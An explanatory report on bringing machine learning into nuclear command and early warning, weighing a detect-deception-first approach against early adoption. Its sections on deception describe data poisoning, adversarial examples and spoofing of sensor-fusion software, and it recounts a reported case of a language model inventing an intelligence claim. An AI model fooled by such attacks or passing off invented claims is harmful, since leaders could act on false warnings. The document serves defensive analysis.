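# Machine learning in nuclear command and early warning: learning to detect deception before adopting AI

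## How nuclear warning works and where machine learning enters

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a nuclear-armed state learns of an attack and sends orders to its nuclear forces. The American system grew piece by piece from the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components in it, from early-warning satellites and radars to flying command posts and ordinary telephone lines, and dates its last significant upgrade to the 1980s. The United States is now replacing much of this equipment, just as machine learning has become useful for many warning tasks, such as picking a signal out of noise and merging reports from many sensors. Machine learning here means software whose behaviour comes from data rather than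 from rules written by a programmer.

That overlap has produced a dispute about what should come first. One proposed precaution is that a state should learn to recognize forged sensor data and foreign influence campaigns before it lets AI shape what its leaders see in a nuclear crisis. Others would adopt AI soon because it may make warning more reliable, or would allow it in narrow roles under review. Which approach is best depends largely on how the warning system works minute by minute and how much machine learning it already uses.

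### From detection to decision

The American warning system starts with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket motors. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, has published a timeline of a hypothetical Russian attack. In it, a satellite detects the hot plume one minute after launch and transmits the data to several places at once, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at both commands must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If they report medium or high confidence, the president learns of it between the fourth and ninth minutes.

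After satellites detect a launch, large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missile once its motor burns out. For a Russian ballistic missile, Global Zero's timeline puts the burn at four to seven minutes. How soon radar can track a missile depends on where it was launched. For a North Korean launch, the nuclear security researcher Bruce Blair told the NZ Herald, satellites would detect the plume within one minute and two radar sites in Alaska would pick up the missile within a few minutes. The fourth-minute confidence report can be due while a missile's motor is still burning, so it may have to rely mostly on infrared data.

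Sensor data pass through a good deal of software before people see them. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, processing units search the incoming streams for signs of a launch and automatically raise an alert when the data cross a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Other programs then calculate each missile's path, likely point of impact and time to impact. Analysts check the results, but Saltini and colleagues note that pre-configured software does much of the arithmetic because the time is so short.

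Officers then assess the warning together in a series of calls, which Hays (2026) describes in *On the Precipice*. An initial threat conference examines the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference also considers the response options, and an execution conference oversees the sending of any order. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command join over secure lines and follow a structured script. The early conferences exist partly to stop the process. In 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning, officers never moved on to a missile attack conference.

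Analysts disagree about how long a president would have to decide on a nuclear launch. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian territory, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). If the president wants to fire before the attack lands, detection, assessment, briefing and the launch procedure must all fit within the missile's flight time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that this leaves the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. Yet one of its own issue briefs gives a maximum of twelve minutes, and estimates that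 the launch procedure takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. All these estimates depend on assumptions about procedure, and the difference between three minutes and twelve is large enough to change what software could usefully do in that time.

After deciding to launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card, and the Pentagon's command centre sends the order as a short encrypted message over several radio and satellite paths. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Bombers can turn back, but Hays points out that land-based missiles cannot be disabled once in flight.

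Other states run shorter or simpler chains, and the American timetable does not apply to them. Russia's is the closest to the American system, a vast Cold War network that links hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. According to Saltini and colleagues, China has a much simpler system with little old hardware to work around, so it can field new technology faster. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that one failure could disable the whole system. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks but only minutes for regional missiles, which India and Pakistan would face as neighbours.

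### Four ideas that govern the chain

American planners call the system's central demand the always/never requirement. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, in any conditions, and must never detonate or launch by accident or without authorization. These demands conflict. Anything that speeds up an order helps with "always", while locks, codes and second signatures help with "never" but take time. Hays gives the example of permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American warheads, which were designed to slow the process down. He warns that software tuned for speed may gradually remove delays that serve a purpose.

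Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons on the report of an incoming attack, before it lands. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this "launch under attack", whereas Hays calls it "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations. According to the Congressional Research Service, American doctrine during the Cold War held that to deter a massive surprise attack, the United States had to be able to retaliate even after one. The president faces time pressure because the United States wants the option of launching before most of the incoming warheads detonate.

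The president is not required to use the option to launch within minutes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* reports that critics see the combination of this option and sole presidential authority as the greatest risk of miscalculation, while defenders reply that enough American forces would survive a first strike for a president to wait. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, agrees that a president can always hold back and gather more information, but adds that in some circumstances waiting could leave the country worse off. Faster confirmation by AI would be very valuable if the president could not realistically wait, but if waiting is realistic, saving a few seconds matters little and a false alarm is the main danger.

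The main technical safeguard against false alarms is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. An infrared satellite measures heat and a radar measures reflected radio waves, so sunlight glinting off a cloud may register as a launch on the satellite but not on the radar. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert goes out only when at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Practice may be looser in the earliest minutes. Hays supposes that a signal from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. The standard also appears to differ in regional theatres. The Nautilus Institute (2026), summarizing a redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning, describes a doctrine there that accepts possible false warnings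 in exchange for earlier alerts.

Two sensors are valuable because they are independent, and later processing has to preserve that independence. If one program merges the heat signal and the radar track into a single score before a person sees either, a fault in that program affects both. Hays raises a related concern, that automated acceleration could bypass the sensors that should corroborate a first indication.

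Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or sensors for nuclear and conventional missions. Most NC3 systems support both. The satellites that carry nuclear orders spend most of their time on conventional military traffic, and the warning network detects conventional launches as well as nuclear ones. The usual worry is that an attack on shared systems, meant to hinder a conventional campaign, might be mistaken for the start of a nuclear one. Entanglement also makes it hard to tell where AI has entered nuclear warning. A tool that the military buys for conventional missile defence may end up feeding data to command posts that also handle nuclear warning, without anybody having decided to put AI into NC3.

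### Old automation and new

Automation in this field is about seventy years old. The SAGE air-defence network of the 1950s used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first ballistic-missile warning radars relied on automatic processing to filter cluttered returns, and by the 1970s the Defense Support Program satellites were automatically recognizing the infrared signatures of missile plumes. People who say AI has been part of nuclear warning for decades are therefore right in one sense, but they are mostly referring to rule-based software.

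A rule-based program applies conditions that people wrote, such as raising an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the track bends a certain way. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early warning still works largely this way, and that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could predict and verify. In machine learning, engineers instead show a program many examples and adjust it until it sorts them correctly. The resulting program can pick up patterns that no one would think to write as a rule. It can also fail on inputs unlike its examples, and these failures are hard to foresee because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

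Large language models are machine-learning systems that train on vast amounts of text and produce text in reply. They can summarize reports, translate and answer questions. They would enter the chain through the documents that analysts and advisers read, at a different point from a radar classifier. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now going into NC3 as narrow, meaning built for one bounded task, and mostly in supporting roles.

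Before a satellite system may serve the nuclear mission, the Pentagon puts it through a formal certification meant to show that it will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Hays observes that this procedure suits a closed system that doesn't change after it is built. He asks how officials could give the same assurance for learned software, or for data from the large new constellations of smaller satellites. These satellites lack the certification of the older ones, and they are going into orbit before anyone has answered the question.

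### Where machine learning stood in late 2026

In June 2026, War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, where integration stood. They answered that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is putting its effort into AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one area of progress they named within NC3 was cybersecurity.

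Mishra and Reiner had seen more momentum the year before. They compared the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI, with a 2025 statement by the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a promise of human control. Both readings can be right, since Cotton was saying what he wanted and Scharre and Depp were describing where the department was putting its attention. Hays supports the more cautious reading, writing in January 2026 that Strategic Command had begun to explore uses for AI but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision points of NC3.

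The clearest documented use is in data fusion, which merges reports from many sensors into one picture. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data had previously sat in separate systems, which kept NORAD from seeing the whole picture, and combining it let operators assess threats faster. The evidence is weaker for systems closer to the satellites. In *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*, an engineer at the contractor Raytheon told Fox News that the company was working to build both "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" AI into FORGE, the ground system that will handle data from the next generation of infrared warning satellites. The engineer was describing work in progress around 2020, which does not establish that FORGE runs learned software today.

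The newest plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a call for software issued in September 2026 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for military use. Proposals are due by 24 September. The software would turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It must combine live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and display data within five seconds of its arrival, preferably within two. It should attach a confidence score to each alert, show its reasoning, record where its data came from and attribute events to particular actors. Its output would go to human operators and, through direct machine-to-machine links, to "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows".

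The project description does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the plan as an aid to missile defence, at a time when the wars in Ukraine and Iran have left operators short of expensive interceptors and of time to allocate them. The link to nuclear warning is a reasonable inference from entanglement, because the software would handle much the same kinds of data, about the same kinds of missiles, as the people who warn the president. No public document confirms the link. The unit asks for data provenance and reliable notifications when data are degraded, and it favours vendors who can validate their models on representative test cases, but it does not explicitly require the software to detect forged input.

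The table sets these uses beside the others that analysts discuss.

| Function | What is on the public record | What is planned, proposed or inferred | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Rule-based detection in service for decades; experiments by the Missile Defense Agency with AI that tracks missiles in clutter | Learned software in the ground system for new warning satellites | Hays; Fox News |
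| Data fusion | NORAD's Pathfinder | Fusion of space and missile threat data within seconds | Mishra and Reiner; Defense Innovation Unit |
| Network defence | Some AI work on NC3 cybersecurity | Software that finds disruptions and reroutes messages by itself | War on the Rocks; Hays |
| Maintenance | Prediction of equipment failures, as a general supporting use | Wider use across ageing equipment | Mishra and Reiner |
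| Intelligence analysis | Conventional use, from Project Maven in 2017 to recent operations in Iran | Search for hidden signs of an adversary's nuclear activity | Hays; War on the Rocks |
| Nuclear planning | No public example of learned software in use | Strike options that software updates as intelligence arrives | Saltini and colleagues |

Some entries in the second column are weaker than they look. Mishra and Reiner describe what maintenance algorithms do and cite an Army laboratory that trained several for difficult conditions, but they name no nuclear system that depends on one. Project Maven, which applied AI to surveillance data, was a conventional programme. It affects nuclear warning only to the extent that the same analysts and reports contribute to that warning.

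Because much of NC3 is secret, Saltini and colleagues say they "connected the dots" from public documents. On that basis, they expect AI mainly in strategic warning and decision support, with targeting second. They think integration is already under way, partly because of agreements between AI companies and the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Researchers with security clearances at the laboratories test OpenAI's reasoning models on advanced research tasks, and Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate its models' capabilities and risks in the nuclear domain. These agreements show that language models have reached institutions that design and maintain warheads, but they are poor evidence about warning because the laboratories do not run the satellites or the conferences.

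### Where deception can enter

Spoofing is feeding a sensor, network or model a false signal made to look genuine. An influence operation is an organized effort to change what people in another country believe or decide, often with forged or misleading material. Both are meant to make a decision-maker believe something false, but they act at different points in the chain.

An adversary might spoof the technical stages by deceiving a sensor directly or tampering with data on its way to a command centre. Hays considers the connections between old analogue equipment and new digital components particularly exposed. The fusion software is another target, because it has to tell real launches from decoys, odd atmospheric effects and false alarms planted by an intruder. If that software is a learned model, it is also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples the model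 learns from. This can happen long before any crisis, and rule-based programs are not exposed to it. Spoofing could in principle also reach the last stage, the transmission of orders, but sealed codes and the two-person rule guard against this. Cortino and Murphy worry less about a forged launch order than about interference with orders or sensor data that confuses people and slows them down.

An influence operation works through people and the material they read, since it cannot make a satellite register heat. Cortino and Murphy list open sources among the inputs to the monitoring of adversary forces, alongside sensor data, commanders' assessments and classified intelligence, so planted material could influence what officers believe when they join a threat conference. It could also influence the president and advisers, or alarm allies and the public, who would then put pressure on all of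 these decision-makers. In the crisis that Hays imagines, months of attempts to poison AI training data and manipulate public opinion come before the satellites detect any ambiguous heat. By then the people on the call already have a view of what the other side is likely to do, and they interpret an unclear signal accordingly.

In the older arrangement, sensor readings and political context stayed fairly separate until people weighed them together in the conference. The kind of fusion software the Defense Innovation Unit wants would take in both radar feeds and intelligence reports, so a forged signal and a planted report could raise the same confidence score before anyone had looked at either.

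## The case for learning to detect deception first

An adversary who could forge a launch signal, or plant a report that made a false one seem plausible, could influence the most dangerous decision a government can take. The proposal to put detection first responds to that possibility. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Nuclear warning systems, and the leaders who rely on them, are targets of deception.
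2. Machine learning gives an adversary more ways to deceive them.
3. A deception that nobody detects during a nuclear crisis could be catastrophic.
4. A state should therefore be able to detect deception before it lets machine learning shape what its leaders see.

Two works start from roughly these premises but reach different conclusions. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019), a chapter in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues for keeping machine learning out of nuclear command and surveillance altogether. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that humans should keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent certain AI failures.

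### How well the premises hold

Leaders are exposed to deception partly because officials use public material to check a warning. When American sensors indicate a threat, Dumbacher writes, officials may look at satellite data on known military sites, foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. Officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to pass on to their superiors and how to present it. A deepfake, a recording or image fabricated or altered with AI, could reach these officials just as they are looking for confirmation. Dumbacher suggests that an American leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake Russian missile tests for the start of an attack.

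The people who run nuclear forces are targets as well. For the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. They describe how AI can sort large numbers of people into target groups and an adversary can then reach each person through private email, texts, calls or social media, so only the recipients know the messages exist. They also report a concern that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" when technology undermines the information that human relies on. The report presents a range of answers without claiming consensus, so it is better evidence of specialists' concerns than of how often such campaigns happen.

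Machine learning adds to the danger of deception whether a state or its adversary adopts it. A state that does so acquires software that an adversary can fool. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the SIPRI volume he edited, warns that such software is brittle and that an intelligent opponent might defeat it with a simple trick against its sensors. Adversaries can also use machine learning to forge material more easily. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, observes that a decade of progress has made deepfakes easier to produce and harder to tell from genuine recordings.

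The claim about catastrophe rests on the president's sole authority and the few minutes available for a decision. But a forgery would first have to get through the cross-checks and conference calls, so an undetected deception could cause a catastrophe but is far from certain to.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. People and rule-based software can be deceived too, so the argument also depends on the claim that machine learning would let through more deceptions than it would catch. It also assumes that the drawbacks of waiting are acceptable, which advocates of early adoption deny. And a state's own restraint does not stop an adversary from using AI to forge recordings or find weaknesses. The ability to detect deception is therefore worth having whether or not a state ever puts machine learning into its warning system, and the dispute is about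 whether adoption must wait for it.

### The trusted computing base

According to Avin and Amadae, most earlier work on AI and nuclear risk looked at command systems and the vehicles that deliver weapons. They examine more peripheral systems, such as communications satellites, planning simulators and the networks that carry news to officials. They start from the trusted computing base, a concept from computer security. A 1985 US Department of Defense standard defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms" that enforce a system's security policy, which means everything that has to work correctly for the system to be secure.

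To apply the concept to nuclear deterrence, they define the policy the system has to enforce. Authorized people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorized people must never be able to launch. This is close to the always/never requirement, but it also covers detection. The trusted base must then include every system whose failure would break any part of the policy, which brings in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems, possibly including surveillance satellites, as well as NC3.

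Read literally, this definition leaves out an important kind of failure. If a forged attack persuades a lawful president to launch, no unauthorized person is involved and no threat is missed, so none of the conditions is broken. The definition covers such a launch only if "detect" also means recognizing when there is no attack. The case for learning to detect deception first needs this wider reading.

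### New weaknesses at home and cheaper attacks from abroad

Avin and Amadae divide the risks into those a state creates by adopting machine learning and those that others create by using it. They begin the first group with ordinary software, which contains bugs that a patient adversary may find. Engineers test code, prove that parts of it lack certain flaws, and shrink the attack surface, the points where an attacker can interact with the system. To shrink it, they can remove functions, restrict inputs or physically separate a machine from every network. Engineers often cannot limit autonomous software this way, because it needs many functions and inputs, including some from networks.

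Machine learning is harder still to secure, because developers cannot examine what a model has learned as closely as they could examine written rules. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial example, an input altered to make a trained model produce the wrong output. By 2019, researchers had studied the problem heavily for several years, but Avin and Amadae reported that no robust solution existed.

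Avin and Amadae expected machine learning to arrive first at the periphery of the nuclear system, since awareness of the threat had already made engineers more careful with its core. Entangled systems worry them most, because officials often do not think of these systems as nuclear and so scrutinize their security less. They admit that it is not always easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorized launch. This concession is significant because the case for guarding the periphery so strictly depends on such paths.

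Other states' use of machine learning creates risks even for a defender that uses none. No computer system is perfectly secure, so defenders try to make an attack require too many resources or carry too much risk to attempt. A rule that two people must act together to arm a weapon, for example, forces an attacker to corrupt two insiders. Automation reduces the resources an attacker needs. In theory, Avin and Amadae write, it could turn a target from "effectively secure" to "effectively insecure" without any change to the target itself.

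They illustrate this with two scenarios, because the real details are secret. In one, country A wants to be able to monitor or disrupt the computers behind country B's nuclear forces. It gathers information about B's equipment, uses machine learning to sort through large amounts of mostly irrelevant data, searches for flaws with automated tools and hides its origin behind other people's computers. A could do all of this without machine learning, but more slowly, with more staff and a greater chance of discovery.

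In the other scenario, A tries to change minds in B so that B devotes less money and talent to nuclear forces, or becomes less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear attack. A identifies the legislators, officers and potential recruits whose decisions matter, works out what shapes their opinions, and tests tailored messages to see which ones change behaviour. Forged videos might reinforce what a group already believes.

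Neither scenario involves a forged missile attack, and the influence campaign may be designed to make B less likely to fire. Avin and Amadae see such operations as dangerous because they create uncertainty. A state that does not know whether an intruder has impaired its nuclear systems may trust them too much and make reckless threats, or trust them too little and strike early. This is good support for learning to detect intrusion and manipulation, but weaker support for the fear that a spoofed warning could start a war.

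### Why nuclear threats would not solve the problem

A government might try to deter these operations by threatening nuclear retaliation, as the United States did in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. Avin and Amadae doubt that this is wise. Deterrence has a poor record against spying, special operations and other covert action, which cyber operations resemble. Every new trigger for nuclear use also creates another way for a miscalculation or false alarm to start a war. And a defender may not notice a cyberattack, or may mistake it for something else or blame the wrong state.

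Deception makes uncertainty about blame especially serious. If a state threatens nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, a third party might try to start a war between two rivals by making its own intrusion look like the work of one of them. A state could safely make this threat only if it were very good at identifying attackers, and in that case it would have less need for the threat.

### Protect, detect and respond

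Avin and Amadae recommend instead that states make themselves harder to attack. They list measures for each part of the nuclear system under three headings: protection in peacetime, detection of probing, and response to an attack. The table condenses their list. The supply-chain row comes from their own version of the chapter because SIPRI's edition has no separate row for supply chains.

| What needs defending | Protect | Detect | Respond | Machine learning |
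|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision procedure, including crisis assessment and nuclear planning | Strict protocols, secure communication, more decision time | Routine tests, simulations, attribution | Quarantine, attribute, evaluate, neutralize, counter, upgrade | Excluded |
| NC3 | Redundancy, isolation, secure sourcing, formally verified software, no external contracts | Monitoring, testing, attribution | Quarantine, use backups, follow protocol, buy time, attribute | Excluded |
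| Nuclear surveillance | Redundant sensors, diverse phenomena, intelligence fusion, no external contracts | As for NC3 | Quarantine, decouple, use backups, attribute, counter, upgrade | Excluded |
| Conventional surveillance | Cost-benefit analysis and risk assessment; treat as nuclear if entangled | Monitoring, long-term testing, attribution | As for nuclear surveillance | Allowed for monitoring |
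| Nuclear and military personnel | Vetting, training, attractive careers, protection at work and at home | Routine checks, practice attacks, attribution | Counter, attribute, expose, restrict | Allowed for monitoring |
| Public opinion | Education, trust, information about risks, work with the media | Monitoring, counter-intelligence, attribution | As for personnel | Allowed for monitoring |
| Infrastructure | Better cyber-defences, with priority for high-value assets | Industry standards, monitoring, attribution | Assess, bypass, rebuild, upgrade | Allowed for monitoring |
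| Supply chain | Trusted sources, security requirements, purpose-built systems for NC3 | Monitoring, testing, attribution | Assess, report, recall, upgrade | Allowed for monitoring |
| Research, testing and maintenance | Procurement rules, security budget, expert and vetted staff | Oversight, counter-intelligence | Evaluate, counter, attribute | Not addressed |

The top three rows go well beyond putting detection first. Avin and Amadae want governments to write the exclusion of machine learning into their procurement rules and count it among the good practices that nuclear-armed states should share. They say machine learning "currently" cannot enter these systems without creating new vulnerabilities, so their view might change with the technology, but they set no test for ending the exclusion.

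Avin and Amadae are more relaxed about using machine learning to watch for attacks on conventional systems, staff and public opinion. They do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a mistaken alert about a network or a propaganda campaign leads to an investigation, and people have time to correct it. Presenters at a Federation of American Scientists workshop were similarly less concerned about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision that nobody can check (FAS, 2025). Monitoring public opinion raises a different problem, because in a democracy it could mean watching one's own citizens. Avin and Amadae do not say in any detail who would do this or under what limits.

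The exclusion would also cover more systems than the table suggests. Entanglement is so common that the rule to treat entangled surveillance as nuclear could apply to NORAD's Pathfinder and perhaps to the fusion software the Defense Innovation Unit wants to buy. In their text, Avin and Amadae soften the rule by accepting a cost-benefit analysis and a full risk assessment as the minimum for conventional surveillance.

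In 2019 the advice was mostly to keep machine learning out of nuclear command and early warning. FAS reports a shared understanding at its workshop that AI is already part of early warning and signals processing, although *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes existing warning systems as semi-automated. If any of that AI uses machine learning, a government that followed the advice today would have to remove working equipment.

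### Dumbacher's condition

Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closer to saying that one step must precede the other. She argues that humans must continue to control early warning until engineers can prevent "problems inherent to AI, such as hallucinations and spoofing". A hallucination is a false output that a model produces without anyone having deceived it.

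Her technical argument is that good models learn from comprehensive data that people have cross-checked, and no such data exist for nuclear attacks because there have been none since 1945. Engineers would probably have to train a detection model on missile tests, space-tracking records and synthetic data. They would also have to stop it from reporting nonexistent attacks or overstating its confidence, which she considers a significant technical hurdle. If the model raised an alarm, its users would often be unable to see why. She also cites research in which people with average familiarity with AI tended to defer to a machine's output.

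She proposes that data-merging software should not replace the operators who report incoming missiles. She would keep the confirmation of launches from satellite or radar data only partly automated, and have officials on a crisis call consider only verified and unaltered data. Within the nuclear command system, she would limit AI and automation to cybersecurity, business processes and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. She accepts much wider use elsewhere in the military, including translation and comparing pictures of bombers on an airfield from one day to the next.

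Her use of "until" implies that AI could enter early warning once engineers had solved these problems, but she also writes that early warning and command should be off-limits because the risks outweigh the benefits. The two statements are compatible if the ban is provisional. Even then, it could last a long time, because she asks engineers to prevent hallucination and spoofing, which is much harder than making them rare.

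She is right to treat hallucination and spoofing together, because an official who receives a false report may not know which one produced it. *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, relays a CNN report of September 2026 about a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters. American forces had intelligence that the ship was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and aircraft with armed troops took off to board it. Officials who were still seeking corroboration averted a confrontation when they found, minutes before the operation began, that a language model had invented the claim, apparently after combining classified intercepts with material from the internet. Nobody had deceived the Americans, so a tool that looked only for forgeries might have found nothing wrong.

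Some dangers of AI would remain even if a state could detect every deception. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could raise the risk of war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

### What the ability to detect deception would consist of

Together, the two arguments suggest that a state would need five things, rather than a single piece of software, before it could claim to be able to detect deception.

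Avin and Amadae call for redundant sensors and diverse phenomena, which is the principle behind dual phenomenology. Imitating both a missile's heat and its radar track, at matching times and places, is harder than fooling a single instrument, as long as the two data streams stay separate. Diverse sensors do little against a forged speech by a foreign leader, because radar cannot check whether a speech is real.

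Avin and Amadae list the capacity for attribution in almost every row of their table. Attribution is a separate skill from detection, since analysts may know that a signal is false without knowing who sent it. Blaming the wrong state could turn a failed deception into a real crisis. Attribution becomes easier if agencies record where information came from and what has happened to it since. Dumbacher cites the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which discloses in its reports when a machine has generated the content. She wants intelligence agencies to standardize how they tell policymakers that data are synthetic or augmented.

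Avin and Amadae described the forensic detection of fake recordings as a field in its infancy. Wilde relies more on better institutional safeguards than on digital ones. For a warning centre, this might mean a trained person with the authority to hold back a suspicious recording, and a reliable way to ask the supposed speaker whether it is real. Dumbacher wants analysts, policymakers and their staffs to learn the kind of suspicion that businesses teach employees about fraudulent email. Analysts also need the trust of leaders, who may prefer to believe what they have seen on their own phones. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that decision-makers need tools to assess an AI system's conclusions, because control of the final launch decision may not be enough.

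Avin and Amadae recommend regular simulated attacks, including practice attacks on personnel, and want people with access to classified information to test how an adversary might use machine learning. Exercises with forged inputs would measure how many forgeries a team catches and how many genuine signals it wrongly rejects. The second number matters because a team that became too suspicious might dismiss a real attack, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The exercises need to be strictly separate from live systems to avoid a repeat of NORAD's 1979 false alarm.

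One component is longer decision time, because careful checking takes more than the few minutes a president may have. Avin and Amadae include more decision time among their protections, and Dumbacher suggests that the law could require a period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a launch decision. She also suggests requiring a president to confer with congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike. In her view, the United States can put accuracy ahead of speed because enough of its forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Longer decision time needs no new technology and makes all the other components more useful.

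### Whether "first" means "never"

The most serious objection to this plan is that, by its own premises, detection can never be complete. If no computer system is perfectly secure, no detector of deception will be either. Adversaries adapt, and whatever standard a state reaches, someone can imagine a forgery that would get through. A rule that forbids adopting AI until detection is complete would therefore forbid it permanently. Supporters of excluding AI altogether could accept that result, but it is a real problem for anyone who wants AI adopted once detection has been learned.

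A state can set a threshold short of perfect detection. Avin and Amadae similarly say that defenders aim to make attacks impractical under most expected conditions. Officials could test the existing warning process and the proposed one on the same mixture of genuine and forged inputs, and adopt the new process only if it was fooled less often and missed no more real attacks. This comparison also answers the complaint that the rule holds machines to a standard that people do not meet.

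Such tests have limits. If a detector catches all of 300 forged inputs, its testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 forgeries of that kind. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 tests with no misses. Even then, the figure would apply only to forgeries like those in the test, and a capable adversary would look for something different. A state would need to retest a threshold regularly and could not rely on it without diverse sensors and time to check.

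FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* accepts that AI will probably enter warning sensors and decision support first, and calls for officials to consistently assess hazards such as automation bias, hallucination and exploitable software flaws. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers policymakers five principles for bringing AI into the nuclear enterprise, the first being that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command. The threshold for adopting AI could also differ by task, since software that helps decide whether a launch is real needs far more protection against deception than software that predicts when a generator will fail.

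Boulanin reports that some contributors to the SIPRI volume feared nuclear-armed states would lower their safety and reliability standards to keep a technological edge. A military that both wanted the software and set the test for it would have a reason to choose an easy test, and secrecy would make this hard for outsiders to notice. For the sequence to work, people who do not answer to the buyer would have to set the threshold before procurement begins and have the power to reject any system that fails to meet it.

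## The case for adopting AI soon and the case for limited use under review

While a state sets such a threshold and runs its tests, it keeps relying on its existing warning system. Supporters of early adoption consider that wait a risk. They want machine learning in warning and decision support soon, with people still deciding whether to launch. Other analysts would judge each use separately instead of delaying or rushing them all. They would allow uses where a mistake does little harm and review the rest before anybody relies on them.

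### Why adopt soon

Few sources make the full case for early adoption. The arguments come from military commanders, an official commission, and analysts who list the benefits of AI before urging caution.

Part of the case for adopting AI soon is the amount of data. Hays notes that operators could not filter even the first warning radars' returns unaided. Today's centres also receive satellite data and intelligence feeds. The few minutes a president has to decide depend on how quickly and accurately somebody interprets it all. Hays describes work on software that would separate real launches from space debris and reflected sunlight. He also imagines decision aids that would work like war games in near real time, showing how an adversary might respond to a particular American move.

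US Strategic Command has endorsed moving toward AI adoption. General Cotton's March 2025 statement, which promised human control, also asked for data scientists and cited opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). Admiral Richard Correll now leads the command. Salem's *STRATCOM*, a trade newsletter report, says he told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time, and that new technology made decisions about the future deterrent more urgent. Correll was listing programmes side by side, so his remark is weaker evidence than Cotton's of a plan to put AI inside nuclear command.

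The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, took a similar position in its 2021 final report. It favoured using AI to help give early warning, detect launches and combine data from several sensors to check the readings from a single one. It also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

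The most persuasive argument for adopting AI soon is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz (2026), who sets out the arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reasons that recognising a launch sooner could give a leader more time for slow, deliberate thought. New missiles make that extra time more attractive. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, estimates that leaders usually have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and weigh a response, but fewer than ten against boost-glide weapons. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get closer before anyone detects them.

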